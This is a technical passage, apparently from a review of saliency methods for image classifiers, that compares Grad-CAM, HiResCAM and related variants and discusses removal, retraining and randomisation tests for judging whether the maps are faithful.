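Draelos and Carin compared the two methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs in which objects from 20 classes are outlined. They removed the global average pooling from a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, because the two methods give identical maps with it in place. They measured how far each map was from the locations the network used, taking the HiResCAM map as the reference for those locations, so HiResCAM's distance was 0 by definition. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03 depending on the class and network. This shows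 that Grad-CAM's error also occurs in trained networks, though the networks tested were versions of ResNet and DenseNet that few people use.

Crowd workers preferred Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's, although Grad-CAM's are less faithful. In 3,750 judgements of 250 pairs of maps, they found Grad-CAM's highlights bigger, rounder and more focused on the labelled object for most classes. For sofas, they called Grad-CAM more focused in 80% of judgements and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped the outlined objects slightly more, with 31.8% overlap on the ResNet compared with 29.1% for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin conclude that overlap with the object must not be used to test whether a map is correct, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks. They also show chest CT scans in which Grad-CAM suggests that a network found lung abnormalities by using the heart and body wall, while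 HiResCAM highlights the lungs.

### Grad-CAM++

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) had already described another effect of averaging. For example, three dogs of different sizes in one image might each activate a different channel, in 15, 4 and 2 cells of an 80-cell grid. If the gradient is 1 in active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's channel weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller dogs fade from the map even though each active cell counts the same. HiResCAM would give every active cell a score of 1.

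Their solution keeps one weight per channel but changes how to compute it:

wₖ = the sum over p of aₖ(p) × ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖ(p)).

The factors aₖ(p) compensate for size. In the example, setting them to 1/15, 1/4 and 1/2 makes all three weights equal to 1. Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive a general formula for the factors from the second and third derivatives of the exponentiated logit.

Lerma and Lucas showed that this derivation does not work, because it has one equation per class for a far larger number of unknown factors, so infinitely many solutions exist. They also looked at the formula that most implementations use, which amounts to

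aₖ(p) = 1 / (2 + ∂z/∂Aₖ(p) × the total activation of channel k), where z is the logit.

In VGG16, the second term in the denominator was usually small, and the factors stayed close to ½ over 10,000 images. If all the factors are ½, the three weights in the example keep their ratio of 15 to 4 to 2. In practice, Grad-CAM++ is therefore Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. Exceptions occur when the denominator happens to come close to zero. The most extreme factor Lerma and Lucas found was about −1.4 million.

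Dropping negative gradients can make a map less faithful. In the last row of the two-position table, the positive part of the gradient is (2, 0), its average is 1, and the map becomes (3, 1). The map now highlights the second position, even though that position lowers the score by 2. In a network with global average pooling, the method drops every channel that has a negative weight for the class, so its map no longer matches CAM exactly.

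### Highlighting regions the network cannot use

It is usually hard to prove that a map is wrong, because nobody knows in advance what a trained network depends on. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network whose output cannot depend on the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, which make up 24% of its area. They used a version of VGG16 with a final grid of 14 by 14 and, in the first fully connected layer, fixed the weights from the grid's bottom nine rows at zero. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The correct class was among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same network without this constraint.

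They then made 200 test images with one animal in the upper part and another of the same species in the dead zone. Half were spliced from two photographs and half came from an image generator. The table gives the strength of the map inside the dead zone relative to the whole map, calculated from the squared values. A perfectly even map would score about 49.

| Method | Spliced images | Generated images |
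|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM weight channels without using gradients. Score-CAM weights each channel by the network's score for the image masked with that channel's activations, and Ablation-CAM uses the drop in the score when the channel is set to zero. Both do about as badly as Grad-CAM, so the problem is giving each channel a single weight for the whole image, however that weight is computed.

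If an activation cannot affect the output, its gradient is exactly zero, whatever layers come after it. HiResCAM therefore gives zero to unused positions even in this network, which Draelos and Carin's guarantee would not cover because it has three fully connected layers. But a zero in the map does not prove that the position is unused, as the levelling-off example showed.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer and a linear head whose weights for the lower half of the grid are zero. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the image is not black, including in the lower half. The trained network is better evidence, because the positive average in this theorem comes from the ReLU. Reversing the sign of all the head's random weights reverses the sign of the map before the ReLU, and both sets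 of weights are equally likely, so the expected score before the ReLU is zero. Grad-CAM highlights a given position in about half of these networks.

### Whether a grid position is a place in the image

HiResCAM also makes the opposite error, which its perfect score in this experiment does not reflect. Its map is zero wherever the head's weights are zero. After enlargement, this region covers the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the logit. HiResCAM therefore always shows nothing in more than a third of the image, even though pixels there can affect the logit.

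The reason is the receptive field, the window of pixels that can influence one cell of a feature map. The lowest grid row the head can use is the fifth, which corresponds to pixel rows 65 to 80, but pixels as far down as row 170 can influence it. If an animal's paws at row 150 raise the logit through that row of cells, HiResCAM highlights the area around row 70.

HiResCAM's guarantee therefore covers how much each grid cell adds to the logit, but not which pixels produced the cell's activation. To link cells to pixels, Zhou and colleagues say they expect each unit to respond to a visual pattern within its receptive field, and then enlarge the map. Draelos and Carin consider enlargement acceptable because typical convolutional networks preserve spatial relationships.

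There is some reason to expect a cell in a feature map to reflect the part of the image at the same position. When an object moves across the image, the activations it causes move with it, and pixels near the centre of a cell's receptive field affect the cell through many more paths than pixels at the edge. But the architecture doesn't enforce this correspondence. A filter that copies the activation of its left-hand neighbour shifts a feature map by one cell, and three such layers in a row shift it by three. The CAM of that network would still add up exactly to the logit minus its bias, but it would highlight the wrong part of the image. Gradients with respect to the pixels would not have this problem, because backpropagation traces the shifted activations back to the pixels that produced them.

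### Token grids in vision transformers

Vision transformers have no convolutional feature maps at the end, so users have to construct feature maps before applying Grad-CAM. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. It takes the tokens, which are the vectors for the image patches, from the network's final block and arranges them in the order of the patches. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 by 14 grid. The Grad-CAM formulas then apply unchanged, with each coordinate of the token vectors treated as a channel.

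Where the tokens are taken matters more than in a convolutional network. The original vision transformer adds a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches through attention, a step that mixes the vectors in proportions computed from their contents. The head uses only the class token, so after the last attention step the patch tokens can no longer affect the logit. Their gradients are zero there, and the map is blank. Users therefore have to take the tokens before that step. From there, a token's influence on the logit passes through the attention weights, which depend nonlinearly on the tokens, so neither CAM's exactness nor HiResCAM's guarantee applies. Other transformers average their patch tokens and apply a linear layer to the result, and for these the CAM derivation holds again at the layer that feeds the average.

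Even an exact map over tokens may not correspond to locations in the image, because global attention gives each token a receptive field covering the whole image from the first block onwards. The main reason to expect the token grid to match the image is that residual connections carry each patch's own information forward in its own position. How closely it matches may vary from one trained network to another. The later Swin transformer restricts attention to small windows that shift between layers, and Nishankar and colleagues warn that this can leave artefacts along the window borders in gradient-based maps. They also found that rankings of saliency methods on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers.

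### The choice of layer, and a recent variant

Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM localised objects progressively worse at earlier layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet. They attribute this to earlier layers having smaller receptive fields and responding only to local features. Grad-CAM's averaging of each channel's gradient over all positions probably also contributes, because with more layers between the feature maps and the output, there is less reason to expect that gradient to be the same at every position.

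However, late layers have the coarsest grids. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of GoogLeNet, which changed the grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The top-5 localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the network classified slightly worse. They credit the finer grid, but they also added a convolutional layer, so the comparison does not isolate the grid's effect.

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, recommend adding a map from a finer layer when the object covers fewer than four cells of the last layer's grid, two in each direction. An object that covers a fraction ρ of the image covers about ρZ cells of a grid with Z positions. An enlarged map has its peak at the centre of a cell, so an object smaller than a cell can fall between the centres, where no choice of weights can put the peak on it. The four-cell threshold leaves some margin.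 In their brain scans, pituitary tumours covered on average 0.9 cells of the last layer's 8 by 8 grid. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the tumour in 1.3% of these scans and HiResCAM's in 5.7%. With their own method, the peak fell inside the tumour in 7.3% of scans using the last layer alone and 27.7% with a 30 by 30 layer added.

SVD-Fusion CAM also changes the weighting. The gradients can be arranged in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. Grad-CAM replaces every entry in a column with the column's average, and HiResCAM leaves the table unchanged. SVD-Fusion CAM uses singular value decomposition to break the table into patterns ordered by strength, each consisting of a map over positions and a weight for each channel. It rebuilds the table from only the strongest one to three patterns, then multiplies each entry by the corresponding activation, as HiResCAM does.

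Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that, among all tables built from a given number of patterns, theirs gives the tightest bound on the error in predicting how small changes to the activations change the score. Grad-CAM's table can never do better than the best single pattern. The theorem therefore supports choosing the new method over Grad-CAM, but not over HiResCAM, whose error is zero by the same measure. Even the five strongest patterns account for only 63% to 69% of the squared gradient, so the discarded part is not small.

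The evidence for discarding it comes from localisation. In last-layer maps of the brain scans, the tumour's share of the map was 2.19 times its share of the image with the new weighting, compared with 2.02 times with HiResCAM and 1.65 times with Grad-CAM. Another test restored pixels in the order of their scores and tracked the network's output. The full method was about level with HiResCAM in that test, on both the scans and a set of photographs. It therefore seems better than HiResCAM at finding tumours but no better at showing what the network used.

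Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues note that all three weightings coincide at a layer that feeds directly into global average pooling. Their EfficientNet networks end in such pooling, but the maps differed because the team took the feature maps just before the last activation function, whose slope varies with position. If they had taken them just after that function, the gradient would have been uniform across positions and the choice between the three methods would have made no difference.

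## Faithfulness, and tests that remove the highlighted regions

The crowd workers who preferred Grad-CAM's maps to HiResCAM's were judging plausibility, which is how well a map matches what a person expects to see highlighted. Faithfulness is how well a map matches what the network's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that researchers often conflate the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that the model never used.

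Their paper is about language systems, but its advice also applies to images. People cannot tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Human-labelled answers don't help either, because an explanation must also be faithful when the model's prediction is wrong. This supports Draelos and Carin's conclusion that localisation scores, which measure how much of a map falls on an annotated object, cannot test faithfulness.

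Explanations can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer.

### Stability, completeness and the choice of question

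A faithful map need not be stable under small changes to the input. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) treats faithfulness and stability as separate properties. Many researchers nevertheless use instability as evidence against a map. Jacovi and Goldberg trace this to an assumption that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The gradient of the earlier rippled line, x + 0.01 sin(1000x), is a counterexample. It changes sharply between points with almost the same output, yet it is correct at each of them. By contrast, a map that always highlights the centre of the image is perfectly stable but contains no information about the network.

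Completeness doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A map is complete even if it assigns the whole difference between the output and the baseline output to one randomly chosen pixel.

Even a well-made test of faithfulness depends on which question the map is supposed to answer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss a measure called infidelity, which compares the change in output that a map predicts with the change that occurs:

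infidelity = the average over perturbations I of (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Here φ is the list of scores, and φ · I adds up each score times the change in its input. Whoever runs the test chooses the perturbations, and the best score depends on that choice. For the earlier saturating function, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient, which is 0, has the lowest infidelity when the perturbations are small. If the only perturbation is the full step from 2 down to the baseline of 0, the output falls by 1 and the best score is ½, the average slope that Integrated Gradients uses. The gradient is therefore a perfectly faithful measure of sensitivity to small changes here, but not of the effect of removing the input.

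### How removal tests work

Most tests of faithfulness mask parts of the input and record how the output changes. An early version, pixel flipping, switched the pixels of black-and-white images to the opposite value one at a time. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to regions of colour photographs:

1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by their scores in the map.
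2. Replace the highest-ranked square with random colours and record the class score.
3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue for L squares.
4. Average the drops in the class score, over the steps and then over many images.

With x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the image after k replacements, the result for one image is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum from k = 0 to L of [f(x) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)].

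AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, or 15.7% of each image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. The best maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the layers while keeping its total constant, and gradient maps did worst. On one collection, removing squares in the order of their gradients lowered the network's score less than removing them at random. Samek and colleagues attribute this partly to the images in that collection differing from the training images, and partly to gradients addressing a different problem. A low AOPC is therefore not evidence that a gradient map is wrong about sensitivity.

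*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two versions that are now common. The deletion test removes pixels from the highest score to the lowest and plots the probability of the class against the fraction removed. A small area under this curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

They used different fills in the two tests. They deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value, because a good classifier can infer the detail missing from a small blurred region from its surroundings. Inserting pixels into a blank canvas can create false evidence, since an oval patch of the photograph, for example, may look like a balloon.

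*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because it starts from the original image, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from it. The paper also reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps score better on insertion. One method can therefore win on deletion and another on insertion because of how concentrated their maps are.

Deletion and insertion use only the ranking of the pixels. Faithfulness correlation, which *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* introduced, also uses the sizes of the scores. The researcher draws many random sets S of k pixels and computes

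the correlation, over the sets S, between the sum of φᵢ for i in S and f(x) − f(x with the pixels in S set to the baseline).

A value of 1 means the summed scores predict the drops perfectly, up to a constant factor and offset. This relaxes the condition that Ancona and colleagues studied, under which the sums had to equal the drops. Deletion and insertion also treat a fall in the output as a loss of evidence, which makes sense for a class probability but not for a numerical output such as a person's age.

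### What redundancy does to the tests

In the earlier example f = max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the output is 1 before any deletion, 1 after the first and 0 after the second, whichever input is deleted first. Every map therefore gets the same deletion score, including one that gives all the credit to x₁.

Adding a third, independent input leads to outright contradictions. Let f = max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4x₃, which outputs 1.4 at (1, 1, 1). The table shows the output at each step of the two tests and its average over the steps.

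| Order | Deletion | Average (lower is better) | Insertion | Average (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 0.85 | 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.80 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 0.95 | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 0.95 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.80 | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 0.85 |

Removing one input at a time lowers the output by 0, 0 and 0.4, so a map of these individual effects ranks x₃ first. A map of contributions, with scores of ½, ½ and 0.4, ranks it last. The contribution map does better on the full deletion test, but the map of individual effects does better if the test stops after one removal. The order x₁, x₃, x₂ is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion, because x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable: adding either one restores their joint contribution to the output, but both must be removed to eliminate it.

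Faithfulness correlation changes just as much with the size of the removed sets. For single inputs, the contribution map's scores are ½, ½ and 0.4 and the removal effects are 0, 0 and 0.4, so the correlation is −1, the worst possible result. For pairs, with the same map and function, the summed scores are 1, 0.9 and 0.9 and the removal effects are 1, 0.4 and 0.4, so the correlation is +1, the best possible result.

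Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests rely on the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts of an input contribute independently. Shanklin and colleagues prove that some common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency, the drop in output when only the selected parts remain (smaller is better), and comprehensiveness, the drop when those parts are removed (larger is better). For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 1), selecting x₁ alone gives a drop of 0 on both criteria, which is the best possible sufficiency and the worst comprehensiveness.

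Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" can be defined in more than one way, and that the choice of definition must depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice in which US lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a low income and a past default would each have been enough for refusal. Naming only the income is sufficient to explain the decision, but an applicant who then earns more will be refused again because of the default.

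### The objection that masked images are unfamiliar

The main objection to removal tests concerns the masked images themselves:

1. Training shapes a network's output only on images like the training images.
2. A photograph with grey holes is unlike them.
3. The output may therefore fall because of the holes, even if what remains of the photograph contains enough evidence for the class.
4. A removal test counts the whole fall as a sign that the missing pixels mattered.
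5. Different maps produce holes of different shapes, so this error need not cancel out when a researcher compares two maps.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) showed how large the effect can be. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after a random 90% of the pixels in each were replaced with the average colour. The same architecture reached 63.53% when it was trained from scratch on photographs altered in this way. Most of the information about the class was therefore still in the altered photographs, but the first network couldn't use it.

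This supports the third premise, but the first network still cannot classify photographs with these pixels removed. Someone who wants to know how well it will classify photographs taken through a dirty lens has no reason to correct for the fall in accuracy. The objection applies when people use that fall to measure how much evidence the missing pixels contained.

### Retraining on masked images

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network so that images with pixels removed are no longer unfamiliar to it. In their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), they compute a map for every training and test image, replace the top-scoring 10% to 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and train networks from scratch on the modified images. Accuracy should drop more when the map is better. They tested 18 kinds of map on three large collections of photographs and trained five networks for each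 setting.

Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better than a random choice of pixels, and often worse. Applying SmoothGrad to them didn't help, but two of its variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance over the noisy copies of the image.

Hooker and colleagues concede that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain. For example, a faithful map of the wolf and husky classifier highlights the snow. If someone removes the snow from every photograph and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy then stays high, so ROAR gives the faithful map a poor score.

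The same problem affects the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR. Only four of the 16 features contained the signal, and the researchers treated a ranking that put the other 12 first as the worst possible. When they removed features in that order, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the four signal features. However, all 16 features also shared a random disturbance, and a least-squares model gives weight to the other 12 to subtract that disturbance from the four. The original model therefore did depend on the 12. The drop in accuracy without retraining correctly showed this dependence, whereas ROAR, which retrains the model, shows where the data contain information about the label.

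Retraining also lets the new network learn from the mask. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions that the positions of the missing pixels are an extra cue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured the strength of this cue on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on the masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for one trained on the full images. If a map outlines the object precisely, removing the highlighted pixels can leave a hole in the object's shape, which keeps the accuracy high and lowers the map's score.

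ROAR favours blurry maps as well. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half the pixels from each image in a set of bird photographs. The retrained network classified 71% correctly when the missing pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. Neither mask contains any information about a network, yet the rectangle would score much better under ROAR.

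Song and colleagues then blurred real saliency maps. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring uses only the map and so cannot add information about the network. Grad-CAM's scores showed no clear change, because its maps are already coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised the possibility of this bias toward smooth maps. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed that paper's method on ROAR, but the two scored about the same after the researchers smoothed their method's maps.

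The blurring result is weaker evidence than the rectangle result. Blurring cannot add information, but it can average out noise and make the remaining information easier to use, so the better scores of some blurred maps may reflect a real improvement.

### Filling the holes by interpolation

Rong and colleagues' own test, ROAD (remove and debias), leaves the network unchanged and tries to make the holes hard to notice. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

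x = 1/6 × the sum of the four direct neighbours + 1/12 × the sum of the four diagonal neighbours

Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations depend on one another, so a program solves them together. Adding a little random noise then keeps a network from recognising the filled pixels by their smoothness.

Rong and colleagues judged the fill by whether different versions of the test agreed. They ranked eight kinds of map on CIFAR-10, once by removing the most relevant pixels first and once by removing the least relevant first, which produces the same sequence of images as insertion in reverse. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a constant fill and 0.58 with interpolation. Retraining also changed the rankings much less with interpolation. The correlation between the rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were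 removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when they were removed last. Skipping the retraining cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33.

Tests that agree can still be wrong, because they can share a bias. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD scores in 78 of 81 comparisons. The two removal orders also need not always agree. In the three-input example above, they disagree because of the function itself, not the choice of fill. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable, since a method could be particularly good at finding irrelevant pixels.

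Interpolation also changes what "missing" means. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between replacing a feature without regard to the others and replacing it with values that are likely given the others. Interpolation approximates the second with little computation. This kind of replacement keeps the image realistic, but it can restore the evidence that was removed. If the surroundings of a small hole determine its colour, the network loses almost no information, however heavily it relies on that spot. In large holes, interpolation produces smooth patches that few photographs contain.

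### Fine-tuning on random masks

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, compromise between retraining the network from scratch and leaving it unchanged. They fine-tune it once, on images with up to a fraction β of the pixels randomly masked. The masks don't depend on any saliency map, so they cannot leak information from one, and the same fine-tuned network can be used to compare all the methods.

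The test then removes only a random share of the highlighted pixels. If the map selects the top s of N pixels, this share is the smaller of a chosen fraction α and βN/s, so the number of missing pixels never exceeds βN, the maximum during fine-tuning. The score is the average drop in accuracy. For a companion score, the test removes pixels from outside the selection in the same way.

To check the test, Zheng and colleagues made maps with a known order of quality by replacing increasing shares of one map with noise, assuming that more noise makes it worse. The table gives the correlation between this known order and the order that each test produced when removing highlighted pixels, where −1 is perfect. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

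| Test | SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.68 | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Partial removal, no fine-tuning | −1.00 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −1.00 | −0.60 | −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ordinary removal and ROAR ranked the maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order, and only F-Fidelity came close to the correct one. In the other two columns, partial removal ranked the maps perfectly without fine-tuning, so most of the improvement there came from removing fewer pixels.

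Distinguishing a map from noisy copies of itself is easier than ranking two different methods, and the result is not very informative if the original map was unfaithful. The limit on the number of missing pixels doesn't control where they are. Fine-tuning scatters them over the whole image, while the test concentrates them in the highlighted region. F-Fidelity and ROAR both count correct answers, so they are poorly suited to checking maps of a network's mistakes.

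F-Fidelity still tests a network other than the original, though one closer to it than ROAR's. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by fine-tuning the model with masks before anyone uses it, so people test the same model they use. The paper reports no loss of performance on 16 datasets when RoBERTa, a language model, is fine-tuned this way. This works well for people who train their own models, but it cannot help someone who has to audit a finished one.

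### A case study with breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) study how much these choices matter in practice. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and compared seven saliency methods on 116 test scans. The network was right 57% of the time. In one malignant example, all the maps made for a specific class highlighted the lesion, yet the methods' scores in the deletion test differed widely.

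They removed patches in four ways. Three filled the patches with a value, which was either far darker than any in the scans ("black"), far brighter than any in the scans ("white"), or the darkest in the scan itself. The fourth, attention masking, blocks the chosen patches inside the transformer, so it needs no fill value. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines the attention weights of all layers with gradients.

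| Method | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With the black fill, the best maps barely differ from a random order, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random, but all three methods are clearly better than random with attention masking. Most of the change comes from the random order, whose score rises from 0.355 to 0.512. Black patches therefore seem to lower the network's confidence wherever they are, as we would expect if the objection about unfamiliar images is right.

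The results support a more limited claim than Poolpol and colleagues' conclusion that rankings depend strongly on the fill. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout take the top two places in every column, and they differ by at most 0.01, well within the confidence intervals. The fill had much more influence on whether the maps seemed any good at all. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking as the most principled option, but a network trained only on complete scans may respond oddly to missing patches too.

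The amount of the scan masked had a similarly modest effect. With attention masking, the two leading methods tied at 0.336 over the full deletion curve. Over the first 30% of the patches, Gradient Attention Rollout did better, at 0.110 against 0.117, again with overlapping intervals. Among the lower-ranked methods, HiResCAM did slightly worse than Grad-SAM, another method that combines attention and gradients, on the full curve (0.417 against 0.412), but better on the first 30% (0.133 against 0.142).

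The choice of class mattered more. Some methods use only attention weights and produce the same map for every class. To compare them fairly with the rest, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based map over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order's 0.512. Gradient Attention Rollout's rose from 0.336 to 0.409, about the same as the attention-only methods' 0.407 and 0.413. Much of the leading methods' advantage therefore seems to come from targeting a specific class. However, the averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of a ReLU, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

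Poolpol and colleagues mention two further choices that they did not vary, the patch size and whether to track the network's confidence in the class it predicted or in the true class. The predicted and true classes differ in about 43% of their test scans. If a map explains a mistaken prediction of "benign" while the test tracks confidence in "malignant", removing the highlighted patches may raise the curve because the map is faithful.

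## Does the map depend on what the network learned? Randomisation tests

Randomisation tests destroy what the network learned while keeping the image fixed, whereas removal tests alter only the image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) argue in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that if a method's maps stay the same after randomisation, they cannot help anyone debug the network or find out what it learned from its training data.

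They compare saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps. A person would also expect a bird classifier to use a bird's outline, so someone judging by eye could easily accept that outline as an explanation.

### The two tests

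The first test replaces trained weights with random ones. In the cascading version, Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers in order from the top layer, which produces the logits, down to the first, computing new maps as they went. In the independent version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the others trained. They used Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps, and small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The gradient of a linear function consists of its weights, so it passes this test automatically.

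In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels among the training images and trained the same architecture until its training accuracy exceeded 95%. A network can only do this by memorising the shuffled labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps would not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

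They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute scores, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels.
- Spearman rank correlation with the signs kept.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches.
- The correlation between HOGs (histograms of oriented gradients), which summarise the directions of the edges in each map.

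All four were close to zero when they compared gradient maps with random noise.

### Which maps changed

| Method | Random weights | Permuted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more scattered highlights |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Image still recognisable, signed correlation about zero | Signs change, digit still recognisable |
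| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit keeps positive scores |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also barely changed when the weights were random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The trained network and a completely random one produced virtually indistinguishable maps.

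Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised, so the table's finding for these methods is reliable only for the later layers. Grad-CAM's good result in the table depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

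Integrated Gradients and gradient times input keep the outline of the image because both multiply gradients by the image. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied images by random numbers instead of gradients and found that the structure of the image still dominated, especially when most of the image was black. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found that this multiplication carries the input's patterns into the map, and they warn that the conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

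### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple random network, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces its input. Their network has one convolutional layer with a ReLU, followed by a linear layer, and all its weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. The argument for a single image patch runs as follows:

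1. A filter is active only if it overlaps positively with the patch, meaning that the weighted sum of the patch's pixels is positive.
2. Averaged over many active filters, the parts of the filters unrelated to the patch cancel. What remains is a multiple of the patch.
3. The plain gradient multiplies each active filter by its weight in the linear layer. These weights are as often negative as positive, so the sum is noise.
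4. Guided backpropagation drops the filters with negative weights. The rest add up to roughly the patch, whichever class the user asks about.

Small filters help because the averages settle with fewer samples. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that an error below 0.1 requires at most about a thousand samples. A fully connected layer has to average over the whole image at once, and even with 70,000 units it gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

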